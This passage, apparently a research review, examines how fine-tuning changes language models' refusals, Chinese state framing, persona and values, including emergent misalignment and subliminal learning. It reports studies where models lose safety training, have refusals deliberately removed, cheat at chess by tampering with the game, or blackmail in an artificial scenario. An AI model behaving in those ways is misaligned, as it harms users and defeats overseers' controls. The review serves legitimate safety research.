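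Waight and colleagues matched 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public pretraining dataset, to scripted news or to articles from a state-backed app. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

The two lines of evidence conflict less than the title of Bladon and Bent's paper suggests. Bladon and Bent asked models to judge disputes between countries, whereas Waight and colleagues asked about Chinese leaders and institutions. A base checkpoint could be neutral about an airspace dispute and still repeat official wording when it continues a Chinese passage about the Communist Party. Someone who starts from a Chinese base checkpoint to avoid state framing should therefore test it on both kinds of question, in Chinese and English.

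### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model misbehave much more widely. Betley and colleagues described this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025. A typical experiment trains a model on programming answers with undisclosed security flaws, then tests it on questions unrelated to programming. If base checkpoints were less prone to the effect, that would be a reason to start from one.

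*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained a range of open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Models that had scored as better aligned beforehand deteriorated more (correlation −0.60), and differences in size did not explain this. The paper relates the result to an earlier finding that a misaligned model's internal activity becomes more like that of a base model. On this view, insecure code partly undoes the developer's post-training. A base checkpoint would then have less protection to lose, but it would also start with less, so it need not end up behaving any better.

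The correlation may also arise simply because a high score has more room to drop. And if a model's first score was high partly by luck, its next score will tend to be lower whatever the training does. Comparing different models therefore gives little evidence about the choice of starting checkpoint. The useful comparison is between a base checkpoint and its own instruct release after training both on the same insecure code.

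Good tendencies in a base checkpoint do not seem to prevent emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about aligned AI did not protect a model against it.

### Can a fine-tuner undo a base checkpoint's beliefs?

When the user complained that Dolphin was not uncensored, Hartford replied that the base model has its "own bias and inherent beliefs", which he could not "undo". The evidence supports his first claim, if "beliefs" means tendencies in a model's answers. LLaMA 1 refused requests without having been trained on ChatGPT's answers, Olmo 3's base checkpoint already leaned left on several issues, and the models that Tice and colleagues pretrained differed in how they predicted an AI assistant would act.

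"Undo" is too strong as a general claim. Alibaba's post-training took Qwen 2.5 from near neutral to a strong preference for China, and Nous Research later trained most of the Chinese state framing out of Arete-27B, which started from an instruct release. Developers have far more data and computing power than Hartford did, but these cases show that training can change such tendencies a great deal.

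Hartford described a narrower method. Leaving refusals out of the instruction data avoids teaching the model new ones but may do little to counter those it would produce anyway. For those, he suggested writing a better system message. Results from Tice and colleagues give his view some support, because a large difference between their base checkpoints survived training on more than two million conversations, mostly about other things. Fine-tuners whose data don't address a tendency should expect some of it to remain.

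## What survives when an instruct release is fine-tuned again?

Fine-tuning an instruct release can undo part of its developer's post-training, and the fine-tuner may not notice. Training on harmless data that never mentions safety can weaken refusals. Political framing can also change a great deal, though in the clearest cases that was the purpose of the training. Training on a narrow task can overwrite a model's conversational manner. There is less evidence on whether its name and its description of itself survive.

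### Refusals after harmless training

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data could make a model less safe. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. Both models then gave more harmful answers on average than before. Other researchers later saw the same effect after fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on school mathematics.

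Most experiments of this kind relied on a single training run. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) checked how much the result depended on chance. They trained Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on 14,624 examples from each collection, excluding any questions about safety. Each run lasted five epochs, or passes through the data, and they saved a checkpoint after each. They repeated every run with five random seeds, which determine the chance details of training. These runs and a control experiment produced 150 checkpoints. They used a judge model to count how many of the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, a public safety test, each checkpoint fulfilled.

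Both models became substantially more harmful on both datasets, so the effect was not due to chance, but its size varied with the random seed. After four epochs on Dolly, Llama 3.2 1B fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests. Someone who tested two safety methods with one run each could easily mistake a gap of that size for a real difference between them.

Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned but link to the base checkpoints, so it is unclear which they started from. If they used the base checkpoints, their fine-tuning weakened refusals learned in pretraining, and the result provides little evidence about how well a developer's safety training survives further fine-tuning.

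The control experiment helps to explain the damage. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions but had Llama write the answers itself, then trained it on those. Harmfulness rose far less than it did with the original answers. With the Dolly questions, the model even became safer after one epoch, though it ended slightly less safe than it began. This is roughly what the SFT loss predicts. Write π(y) for the probability that the model gives to an answer y, and ∇ for the slope with respect to the weights. If the answers are random draws from the model itself, the average push on the weights at the start of training is proportional to

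Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1. The pushes cancel out on average, and only the accidents of a limited sample move the weights. Answers from another source do not cancel in this way. The damage therefore seems to come mainly from what is new in the answers, and a fine-tuner whose data resemble the release's own answers should expect more of its behaviour to survive.

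### Safety scores and ability

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, clearly started from instruct releases: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B. They trained each with LoRA on five harmless datasets, using four settings, and asked the resulting models 1,840 unsafe questions. One dataset was Alpaca. The other four, which included multiple-choice science questions, had answers that software can check, so the team could tell whether a checkpoint had learned its task well enough to be useful.

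Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two epochs and then less common. By the last epoch, when accuracy on the task was usually highest, the two 8B models were about as safe as the releases they came from. Llama 3.2 1B was the only model that became more harmful on average. Qwen3 4B gave many harmful answers before fine-tuning, which made it safer. A researcher who stopped after one epoch would have reported much more damage than one who trained until the model was good at its task.

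These results are milder than those of Fraser and colleagues. It is hard to say why, because the two studies used different data and judges, and perhaps different kinds of starting checkpoint. The newer study is the better guide for someone starting from an instruct release, because its models had certainly been through their developers' post-training.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that some of the apparent safety losses reflected a lack of ability rather than a lack of safety. Models trained on the multiple-choice and yes-or-no datasets often answered unsafe questions with a single character. Llama Guard, the Meta model used as the judge, marked many of these answers as unsafe, although a single letter can hardly help anyone commit a crime. The less coherent the answers were, the more often it marked them as unsafe.

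Measuring refusals is also different from measuring safety. If someone asks whether they can stop taking a prescribed drug, a model might explain the risks and recommend seeing a doctor. A judge that detects refusals would count this answer as compliance, while a judge that detects harm might count it as safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored the Alpaca models with one judge of each kind, and the judges did not agree well enough to be interchangeable. Fine-tuning could therefore remove many of a release's refusals while leaving its answers mostly safe, or preserve its refusals while making its other answers more dangerous.

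### An audit of published fine-tunes

Models that researchers train for an experiment may differ from the ones people download. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) reports a November 2026 audit of small models that others had published on Hugging Face. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models with varied purposes, including programming, tool use and cybersecurity, as well as some whose makers had deliberately made them less safe.

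They scored each model from 0 to 100 on four measures, and higher is always better. "Safety" falls when a model complies with harmful requests, "cyber" when it helps with cyberattacks, and "excess" when it refuses harmless requests. "General" is accuracy on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

The Llama 3.2 1B group includes both Meta's base checkpoint and its instruct release, so base, instruct and derivative can be compared directly. The table gives differences from the instruct release, in points.

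| Measure | Base checkpoint | Average of seven derivatives | Range of the derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | −17.5 | −3.1 | −14.2 to +6.2 |
| Cyber | −34.5 | −0.6 | −29.9 to +16.2 |
| Excess | +3.5 | +2.4 | −2.0 to +12.6 |
| General | −13.5 | −9.0 | −12.5 to −1.9 |

Han and Takahashi report an average safety loss of 4.9 points, but they count the base checkpoint as one of the fine-tunes. Without it, the seven derivatives lost an average of 3.1 points, less than a fifth of the gap between Meta's base and instruct checkpoints. In general ability, the derivatives lost two thirds of that gap. In this group, the developer's safety training survived further fine-tuning better than the general test scores did.

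One model, Aegis-SFT-DPO, accounts for most of the safety loss. The other six lost a little over 1 point on average. Aegis-SFT-DPO scores within 5 points of the base checkpoint on all four measures, but the scores don't show whether its maker undid much of Meta's post-training or started from the base checkpoint, which never had that training.

A model whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals also lost less than 2 points on safety. Either the removal worked badly on such a small model, or the safety score depends on much more than refusals. The second explanation would fit the disagreement Vishnubhotla and colleagues found between their judges.

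The four derivatives of Qwen3 1.7B, by contrast, refused many more harmless requests than Alibaba's release. This lowered their average excess score by 20.1 points, while their average safety score rose by 0.7. Fine-tuning can therefore add refusals as well as remove them. The most extreme case was a model fine-tuned to call software functions, which gained 18.5 points on safety and lost 29.7 on excess. Its general ability barely changed, so it had not simply broken down.

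Sushi-Coder, a programming model from the same group, got worse on every measure, losing 13.5 points on safety, 15.8 on cyber, 9.0 on excess and 16.9 on general ability. Such a broad decline looks more like general damage to the model than a specific loss of safety training. Someone who saw only the safety scores would conclude that Sushi-Coder was unsafe and that the function-calling model was much improved.

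The averages are based on sets of seven and four models. All of the models are very small, and Han and Takahashi did not choose them at random. The base checkpoint's scores are less certain than the others because its continuations are harder to judge. The audit is better evidence that fine-tunes of the same release vary widely than of what happens to a typical fine-tune.

### What remains inside the model

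A model that refuses less often after further fine-tuning may still contain much of the mechanism that made it refuse. In an instruct release, harmful and harmless requests produce different internal activity, and part of that difference is a signal that leads the model to refuse. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for this signal in five public medical, legal and financial fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 2 9B.

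Under ordinary conditions, the medical version of Llama refused all 100 harmful requests in one standard test. Chhabra and colleagues then used sampling settings meant to provoke harmful answers. The model complied 1.4% of the time with Llama's chat template and 18.4% without it. Much of the remaining protection depended on the template, so a fine-tuner who replaces it with another format may lose refusals that the model could still produce with the original.

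The signal from the original release still worked in the medical model. When Chhabra and colleagues strengthened it there, the success rate of an automated attack fell from 31% to 4%. Strengthening the medical model's own version of the signal lowered the rate only to 25%. Fine-tuning had apparently blurred the signal without removing the parts of the model that respond to it.

That may not be true of every fine-tune. Han and Takahashi measured how closely the signal in each derivative matched the one in its instruct release, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Among the Llama 3.2 1B models, the match ranged from 0.18 to 1.00. Some models with a nearly perfect match still had much worse scores than the release they came from, so the match is a poor guide to behaviour, and measuring refusals directly is still the only reliable check.

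### Persona

The clearest evidence about persona concerns how models answer. The models that answered dangerous questions with one letter had started as chat assistants, able to explain, apologise and ask what the user meant. Their developers had not set out to change this persona, but training the models on thousands of multiple-choice questions with very short correct answers replaced their conversational manner, even on unrelated questions.

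Further fine-tuning can also make a model's tone cruder. Fraser and colleagues used Google's Perspective API, which estimates how offensive readers would find a text, to score their models' answers when they fulfilled requests for hate speech. After training on Dolly, Mistral's answers became more toxic on average, and the worst ones became much worse. After the same training, Llama fulfilled more of SORRY-Bench's unsafe requests, but the average toxicity of its answers hardly changed. Willingness to answer and tone can therefore change separately, even with the same training data.

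The name that a developer trained into an instruct release should usually survive fine-tuning on mathematics, medicine or programming, just as a model's knowledge of chemistry should mostly survive fine-tuning on Estonian grammar. Most datasets in those fields contain no questions about who the assistant is, so they do little to change its answer directly. Data that do contain questions about the assistant's identity can overwrite the name, and so can answers copied from a teacher model that gives its own name.

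The chat template makes it hard to tell what has survived in the weights. SmolLM3's default system message, for example, will still give a fine-tuned copy its old name, regardless of how fine-tuning changed the weights. Omitting the template can also hide a trait that survived. The post-trained OLMo 2 mostly stopped describing itself as an assistant when run without its template.

Counting the names a model gives can also miss a partial change. Suppose a release gives its developer's name with a probability of 99%, and fine-tuning lowers this to 70%. If the software always picks the most likely token, it will output the old name both before and after fine-tuning. Comparing the probabilities would show how much fine-tuning has weakened the old answer and how close another answer is to replacing it.

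### Arete-27B and Chinese state framing

Arete-27B is a good test of whether a fine-tuner can deliberately change the political framing of a finished model. Nous Research built it from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which it chose because that was the strongest model people could run on their own machines, and because it often refused, deflected or repeated the Chinese Communist Party's account when asked about sensitive subjects. Nous used only supervised fine-tuning, on about 53 million tokens, with answers generated by Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines.

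Nous Research measured the results with 803 prompts about subjects that the Chinese government censors or has an official account of. The prompts cover freedom of expression, state ideology, state control of markets, education, data privacy and surveillance, democracy, and the environment. Each comes with two to four facts from a source such as a statute, news report or research paper. *Arete-27B* counts 564 prompts that ask for a documented fact, 222 that test whether the model accepts the official interpretation of an event, and 17 that are worded to rule out an evasive reply.

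xAI's Grok 4.7 judged the answers without being told which model had written each one. It marked each required fact as stated, missed or contradicted. It also assessed whether the answer adopted the Chinese state's account as its own, and had to quote the phrase that did so. Merely reporting how the Party describes something did not count. Nous Research refined the judge's instructions on 25 prompts that its staff had graded by hand, revising them three times where the judge's grades differed from the staff's.

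| Model | Fact score (0–5) | Answers adopting the state's account |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 3.96 | 0.3% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 3.65 | 0.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 3.22 | 0.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 3.10 | 15% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.02 | 0.5% |
| Arete-27B | 2.98 | 0.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.58 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.39 | 16% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.32 | 22% |

Fine-tuning cut the share of answers that adopted the state's account from 22%, the highest in the table, to nearly the level of the American and European models. Razzaq reports the largest change for freedom of expression, where the share fell from 60% to 1% and the fact score rose from 0.89 to 2.44. Arete and Qwen were run without random token sampling, unlike the other models. With the other models' setting, Arete's fact score was 2.88 and Qwen's was 2.24, so the improvement was about the same as without random sampling.

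Arete's training also seems not to have harmed its abilities. Its score on Hermes Bench, Nous Research's own test, went from 65.77% to 65.60%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, its score rose from 67% to 70%, though Nous Research does not claim credit for the increase.

On the fact score, an answer gets 5 for stating every required fact, 4 for missing exactly one and 0 for stating none or contradicting any. A 3 is for stating more facts than it misses, but no prompt has more than four facts, so any such answer misses at most one and already earns a 4 or 5. Arete's average of 2.98 therefore mixes high and low scores and doesn't describe a typical answer.

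Qwen scored 0 on 359 of the 803 prompts, and Arete on 216. Qwen's nonzero scores averaged about 4.2 and Arete's about 4.1, so the whole improvement came from Arete scoring 0 less often. Where Qwen had already given at least one fact and contradicted none, Arete was no more complete.

An answer that avoids the question scores 0 for facts but counts as free of propaganda, because it adopts nobody's account. Only about 7 of Arete's answers adopted the state's account, so at least 209 of its 216 zeros for facts must have another cause, such as evasion, ignorance or a simple mistake. The same subtraction gives at least 182 such answers for Qwen, and possibly many more. Arete rarely repeats the official line, but these totals aren't enough to tell whether it became any less evasive.

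All the training and test prompts are in English, and Nous Research has published no results in Chinese. Results from other fine-tunes suggest that the language of the prompts matters. FriendliAI's *Bubba Qwen3.6 27B LoRA 3ep*, a page for a hobbyist's adapter with the same purpose, reports that training narrowed but did not close the gap between English and Chinese answers. On the hardest question, the model still passed only 60% of the time in Chinese.

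"Western values" is also a broader description than the test supports. The judge checked for documented facts and the Chinese state's account, so a model could do well and still repeat another government's propaganda. Nous Research removed every training prompt that overlapped with the test, but the training data cover the same seven subjects. The results therefore show that the change extends to new questions on those subjects, but not whether it extends to other subjects. The company has published the prompts, grading scripts and training data, so others can test a different judge or translate the questions.

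### How deep was the framing?

Arete's small amount of training changed Qwen's answers a lot, which is evidence that the state's account was easy to dislodge, at least in English. It isn't evidence that Alibaba added that account to a neutral model in post-training, because a little well-aimed data might also overturn a habit from pretraining. Nous Research compared Arete with other finished models, but not with the base checkpoint beneath Qwen3.8-27B.

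There are other reasons to think post-training contributed. In Bladon and Bent's tests, Qwen 2.5 favoured China only after post-training. Developers also have an incentive to train for this, because Chinese tests for language models include questions whose correct answers respect the Communist Party's political limits (China Media Project, *Rehabilitating DeepSeek*, 2025). However, Waight and colleagues showed that state media in pretraining data can have a similar effect on answers in Chinese, a language Arete's evaluation left out.

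A second hobbyist's result casts doubt even on the claim that the framing was easy to change. FriendliAI's *BigBubba Qwen3.8 27B LoRA* describes an adapter trained to make the same model, Qwen3.8-27B, state facts about China. The model passed 10 of 18 test questions about such facts before training and 12 afterwards. An adapter made for the older Qwen3.6 also reached 12 when attached to Qwen3.8. Qwen3.6 trained on the same data passed all 18.

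This was a tiny test, and a LoRA adapter changes much less of a model than Nous Research's full training did. But if the difference between the two Qwen generations is real, Alibaba may have trained the newer model more thoroughly on these subjects. How well the framing survives would then depend on which release is fine-tuned as well as on the amount of new data.

Two further experiments would be more informative than either result. One would give the underlying base checkpoint just enough neutral training to answer questions, then test it on the 803 prompts. The other would fine-tune Arete again on unrelated data. If its answers drifted back towards the official account, the original tendency must have survived underneath the new one.

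### R1 1776

The AI search company Perplexity had tried something similar in February 2025. It trained DeepSeek-R1, a finished reasoning model, to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, and published the result as R1 1776. The roughly 40,000 training prompts were in several languages, so R1 1776 is better evidence than Arete of whether such a change can work beyond English. But it is no better evidence of where the framing came from, because Perplexity also started from a finished model and made no comparison with the base checkpoint. DeepSeek has published that checkpoint, so others could make the comparison.

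Few companies that adapt Chinese models have gone this far. China Media Project described Western companies' filtering of state framing as inconsistent, and thought Nvidia might be letting official propaganda through. Anyone who fine-tunes another company's adaptation of a Chinese model therefore can't assume that someone has already filtered out the framing.

### Accidental and deliberate changes

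Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports CTGT's finding that censorship in Chinese models did not carry over to new models trained on their answers. CTGT did not establish why. The article concludes that if a fine-tuner can train censorship out of a model this easily, other guardrails may be just as easy to lose.

The comparison is only partly right, because refusals and political framing seem to change under different conditions. Fine-tuning can remove refusals by accident, as it did in some models trained on everyday instructions. Political framing may be less sensitive to unrelated data, since English post-training did not remove the pro-government answers in Waight and colleagues' experiment. The large changes in Arete came from data aimed at the answers Nous Research wanted to change. These results don't show that framing from a developer's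 post-training would survive an unrelated fine-tune, because the studies of harmless fine-tuning measured safety, not political framing.

Arete's training data consist of direct answers to sensitive questions, which might also make it more willing to answer dangerous ones, but its evaluation doesn't measure this. The hobbyist's test of Qwen3.8 included two safety questions. The model passed both questions before and after training, but so small a test could detect only a severe loss of safety. Running SORRY-Bench on Qwen3.8-27B and Arete, and asking both models who they are, would show whether fine-tuning can change a release's politics without changing its refusals or persona.

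## How much do the fine-tuner's own data decide?

A model fine-tuned from a base checkpoint can still pick up refusals and political leanings that the checkpoint's makers never gave it, because the answers in its training data often come from another developer's model. Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model trained on them the student.

### Refusals copied from a teacher

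Hartford described how early open chat models picked up ChatGPT's refusals. Their makers sent prompts to ChatGPT and saved the replies as training data, so any refusal was included as a correct answer and taught the new model when to refuse and how to word it.

One of Hartford's examples comes from the training data for WizardLM, a chat model. The prompt is a word puzzle about a spy who has to hide "MEET ME TONIGHT" in the last letters of some quotations about success. The saved answer is a refusal to help with illegal or unethical activities, "including espionage". Training on such answers could make a model refuse harmless fiction.

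Hartford used a script to delete as many refusals and biased answers as he could, then trained LLaMA 7B on the rest, following WizardLM's original procedure as closely as possible. The new model and the original WizardLM therefore differed mainly in whether they were trained on the deleted answers, so comparing them is a good way to measure what those answers taught. Hartford wrote that the new model was much more compliant but gave no refusal rates.

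The same issue came up in a Hugging Face discussion of EVA-Qwen2.5, a community fine-tune of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. A user asked why its makers had not avoided refusals by starting from an "abliterated" instruct release, whose weights someone has edited to suppress refusals. Another user replied that EVA was trained from the base checkpoint, so any refusals must have come from its synthetic training data, and that searching this data for "I will not engage" sometimes turns them up. A third user, apparently one of the makers, thought that at most a few rows of refusals remained in the data, too few to matter.

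Nobody in the discussion counted EVA's refusals. Some may also have come from the base checkpoint, since Kissane and colleagues found that an older Qwen base checkpoint already refused harmful requests.

### Value Drifts

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked how training data change the side a model takes on disputed questions. They fine-tuned four base checkpoints (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion weights, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion) on each of two popular datasets. WildChat contains real users' conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Alpaca, which Qi and colleagues also used, is a collection of everyday instructions, all of it written by a model.

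The test had 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. At regular points during training, each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Drift is the change in a stance's average probability from the start of a training stage to the end, so a drift of 0.10 is a rise of 10 percentage points. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

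Fine-tuning on WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama 3 3B's answers about immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 but the supportive share by 0.15. The datasets differed in the same way, since 72.3% of WildChat's examples related to the test questions were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat's neutrality came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. People usually choose these datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, so a fine-tuner could change a model's politics without meaning to.

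The team then applied three kinds of preference optimisation to the fine-tuned models: PPO, which is reinforcement learning against a reward model; DPO, described earlier; and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the model. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this stage causes "minimal to no value drift" with standard data. The table shows how much support changed after training on UltraFeedback, a widely used set of preference pairs.

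| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

These numbers don't fully support that conclusion. SimPO increased support for immigration by more than SFT on Alpaca had. DPO barely changed support, but it reduced neutral answers by 0.10 to 0.13 on all three topics, and on two of them most of that share went to opposition. A safer reading is that preference optimisation on this dataset changed stances less than SFT on WildChat did.

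Bhatia and colleagues explain the smaller effect by a lack of disagreement in the data. The preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets usually take the same side and differ in style. The DPO loss shows why this matters. Suppose each answer y takes one side, s. The probability of the answer is then the probability of taking that side times the probability of the wording given the side. The quantity that DPO increases splits into two parts:

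log r(y⁺) − log r(y⁻) = [log r(s⁺) − log r(s⁻)] + [log r(y⁺ | s⁺) − log r(y⁻ | s⁻)]

As before, r is the factor by which a probability has changed since the stage began. If both answers take the same side, the first bracket is zero and only the wording affects the loss. The model's stance may still shift as a side effect, but DPO doesn't directly reward the shift.

To test this explanation, the team had a Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When training favoured the supportive answers, Llama 3 3B's drift towards supporting immigration was 0.53 with DPO, 0.15 with SimPO and zero with PPO, which penalises moving far from the SFT model. When training favoured the opposing answers, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. Preference optimisation can therefore change a model's values greatly, but the result depends on the method,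 the data and the model's values after SFT.

### Later evidence on SFT and preference optimisation

Some later work agrees that SFT matters most. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models were very close to the finished products on unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating on programming tasks. The team credits pretraining and SFT together and does not claim that the finding holds for other model families. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern for stereotypes in the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2. The model's overall bias score was 59.1% after SFT, 59.9% after DPO and 59.4% late in reinforcement learning.

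In other results, later stages add more. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) measured a different set of biases in Olmo 3 7B and found that they rose from 35.8% after SFT to 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after reinforcement learning. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026), the instruct version of OLMo 3.1 32B showed no increased preference for harmless options after SFT, but a sharp increase after DPO. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 went through the same stages and showed no such increase. Its preference pairs contrasted stronger and weaker reasoning, while the instruct version's pairs compared chat answers. This fits Bhatia and colleagues' explanation that preference optimisation changes whatever differs between the paired answers.

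Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested whether more training can remove a model's existing leaning. They took questions from a US opinion survey on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers. They used these to build training sets with 0% to 100% Democratic answers, then trained 11 models from the Llama 3.1 8B base checkpoint with SFT. Among the models' answers that matched either party, the Democratic share ranged from 0% to 99%.

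A second round of SFT on data that were between 40% and 60% Democratic could bring all 11 models back to an even split. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started, and correcting a strong leaning required a clear majority of answers from the other side. These results favour SFT on answers to the relevant questions for changing an instruct release's politics.

When a training set favoured one party, the model's direct answers to reworded versions of the training questions favoured that party even more than the data did. On survey questions that the training did not cover, the model shifted in the same direction, but by less. A fine-tuner's data can therefore have a very strong effect on the subjects they cover and a weaker one elsewhere.

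### Subliminal learning

A teacher can also pass on a tendency through data unrelated to it, an effect that Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, they told the teacher in a system message that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply containing anything but numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest, without the system message. In the example Willison (2025) reproduces, GPT-4.1 named the dolphin as its favourite animal before this training and the owl afterwards.

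The size of the effect depends heavily on the training method. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher told to love cats. A student trained with the smallest possible LoRA adapter named the cat its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for one whose weights were all trained. The team picked the learning rate that produced the strongest effect for each method, so a typical fine-tuner would probably see a weaker one. Full fine-tuning could also pass on the preference but needed far more data.

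A simplified version of Cloud and colleagues' theory shows why it helps if the teacher and student start from the same weights. Let the student have weights θ and a fine-tuned teacher θ + Δ. For a small Δ, their outputs on the number prompts differ by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. A small training step that moves the student's outputs towards the teacher's changes the student's weights by

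δ = η JᵀJΔ, so that δ · Δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

where η is a positive constant. The step therefore never points away from Δ, even though every prompt is about numbers. Since Δ also contains whatever makes the teacher name owls, the student may pick up some of that too. If the student starts from different weights, its slopes are different and the guarantee no longer holds.

A teacher that gets its preference only from a system message has the same weights as the student, so this calculation does not directly apply. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the message acts much like adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activity. Training on the teacher's output teaches the student to make a similar addition. The same addition can have different effects in different models, which helps to explain why the preference rarely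 transfers between model families.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested small base checkpoints from the Pythia and OLMo families. They counted how many students were more likely to name the teacher's animal than any student trained on neutral numbers. The table also gives the typical increase in that probability among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every neutral one | Median increase in probability |
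|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same random starting weights, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Some transfer therefore happens between unrelated models, but it is usually much weaker than between related ones. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model in the original work.

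The effect can also disappear when the prompt changes. In one experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained the student with a system message that called it ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves, the teacher's favourite, in 97.9% of its answers under that message but 0.9% under Qwen's default one. The untrained model mentioned them in 8.9%. Feng and colleagues dispute the paper's title because they attribute the effect to any restriction on how freely training can change a model, and LoRA is only one such restriction.

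Subliminal learning can pass on cheating as well as favourite animals. Dubiński and colleagues altered a teacher model's internal activity so that it cheated at computer chess by tampering with the game. Students trained only on number sequences the teacher generated tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model without this training.

### Training a base checkpoint on its own instruct release's answers

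A fine-tuner may train a base checkpoint on answers written by the instruct release of the same model. In the notation used earlier, the student starts at B and the teacher is B + D, so D replaces Δ in the calculation above. This suggests that training on the teacher's answers could push the student towards D as a whole, including its refusals and politics, even if the answers are all about cooking. A fine-tuner who chose the base checkpoint to avoid D would then end up with some of it anyway.

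This is an inference, because most of the experiments gave the teacher a single tendency with a system message or a little fine-tuning, whereas D is a much larger change with many effects. Two findings give it some indirect support. Blank and colleagues found that their additions made the number sequences easier to predict across the instruct and reasoning versions of OLMo 3 7B. Tang and colleagues found that preferences could pass between different pretraining checkpoints of the same model.

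The closest practical test is Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*. The team trained a pretrained-only Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data each time, varying which model generated the answers. One version used the original Olmo answers, from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and the others used answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1.

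The team looked for three habits of the finished Gemini: doubting that the year was 2026, blackmailing someone in an artificial scenario, and expressing distress when repeatedly told it was wrong. The first two persisted when Gemini wrote the training answers but not when Olmo did. Distress depended much less on which model wrote them.

Despite their shared name, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights, which the team counts as evidence against subliminal learning as the cause. Ordinary clues in the answers may have been enough. Liu and colleagues found that political preferences also passed from Llama teachers to students from other families, through training data with no explicit opinion questions. Choosing a teacher from another family therefore doesn't guarantee that the student won't inherit its values.

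The Google DeepMind experiment also casts doubt on filtering. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had an answer that mentioned a date. Replacing the teacher's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed the habit of doubting the year, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The pattern was the same for role-play prompts and blackmail. Apparently, the teacher's remaining answers were enough to teach each habit.

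If refusals behave the same way, deleting them from ChatGPT's answers, as Hartford did, would leave a model more inclined to refuse than replacing them with another teacher's answers would. A few rows can also matter more than was assumed in the EVA discussion. Using Gemini's answers for 89 prompts, all from a safety dataset and all refused by at least one of the two teachers, made the student blackmail more often. But none of these experiments measured the student's refusals.

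A direct test would train one copy of a base checkpoint on answers from its own instruct release and another copy on answers from an unrelated model that refuses equally often. The training data could follow the design in *Imprinting* (2026), which uses science and mathematics questions that every teacher can answer correctly and keeps one correct answer from each teacher, so the training sets contain no harmful requests or refusals. If the copy trained on answers from its own instruct release then refused more often, shared weights would be the likely reason.

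### Arete and Inkling

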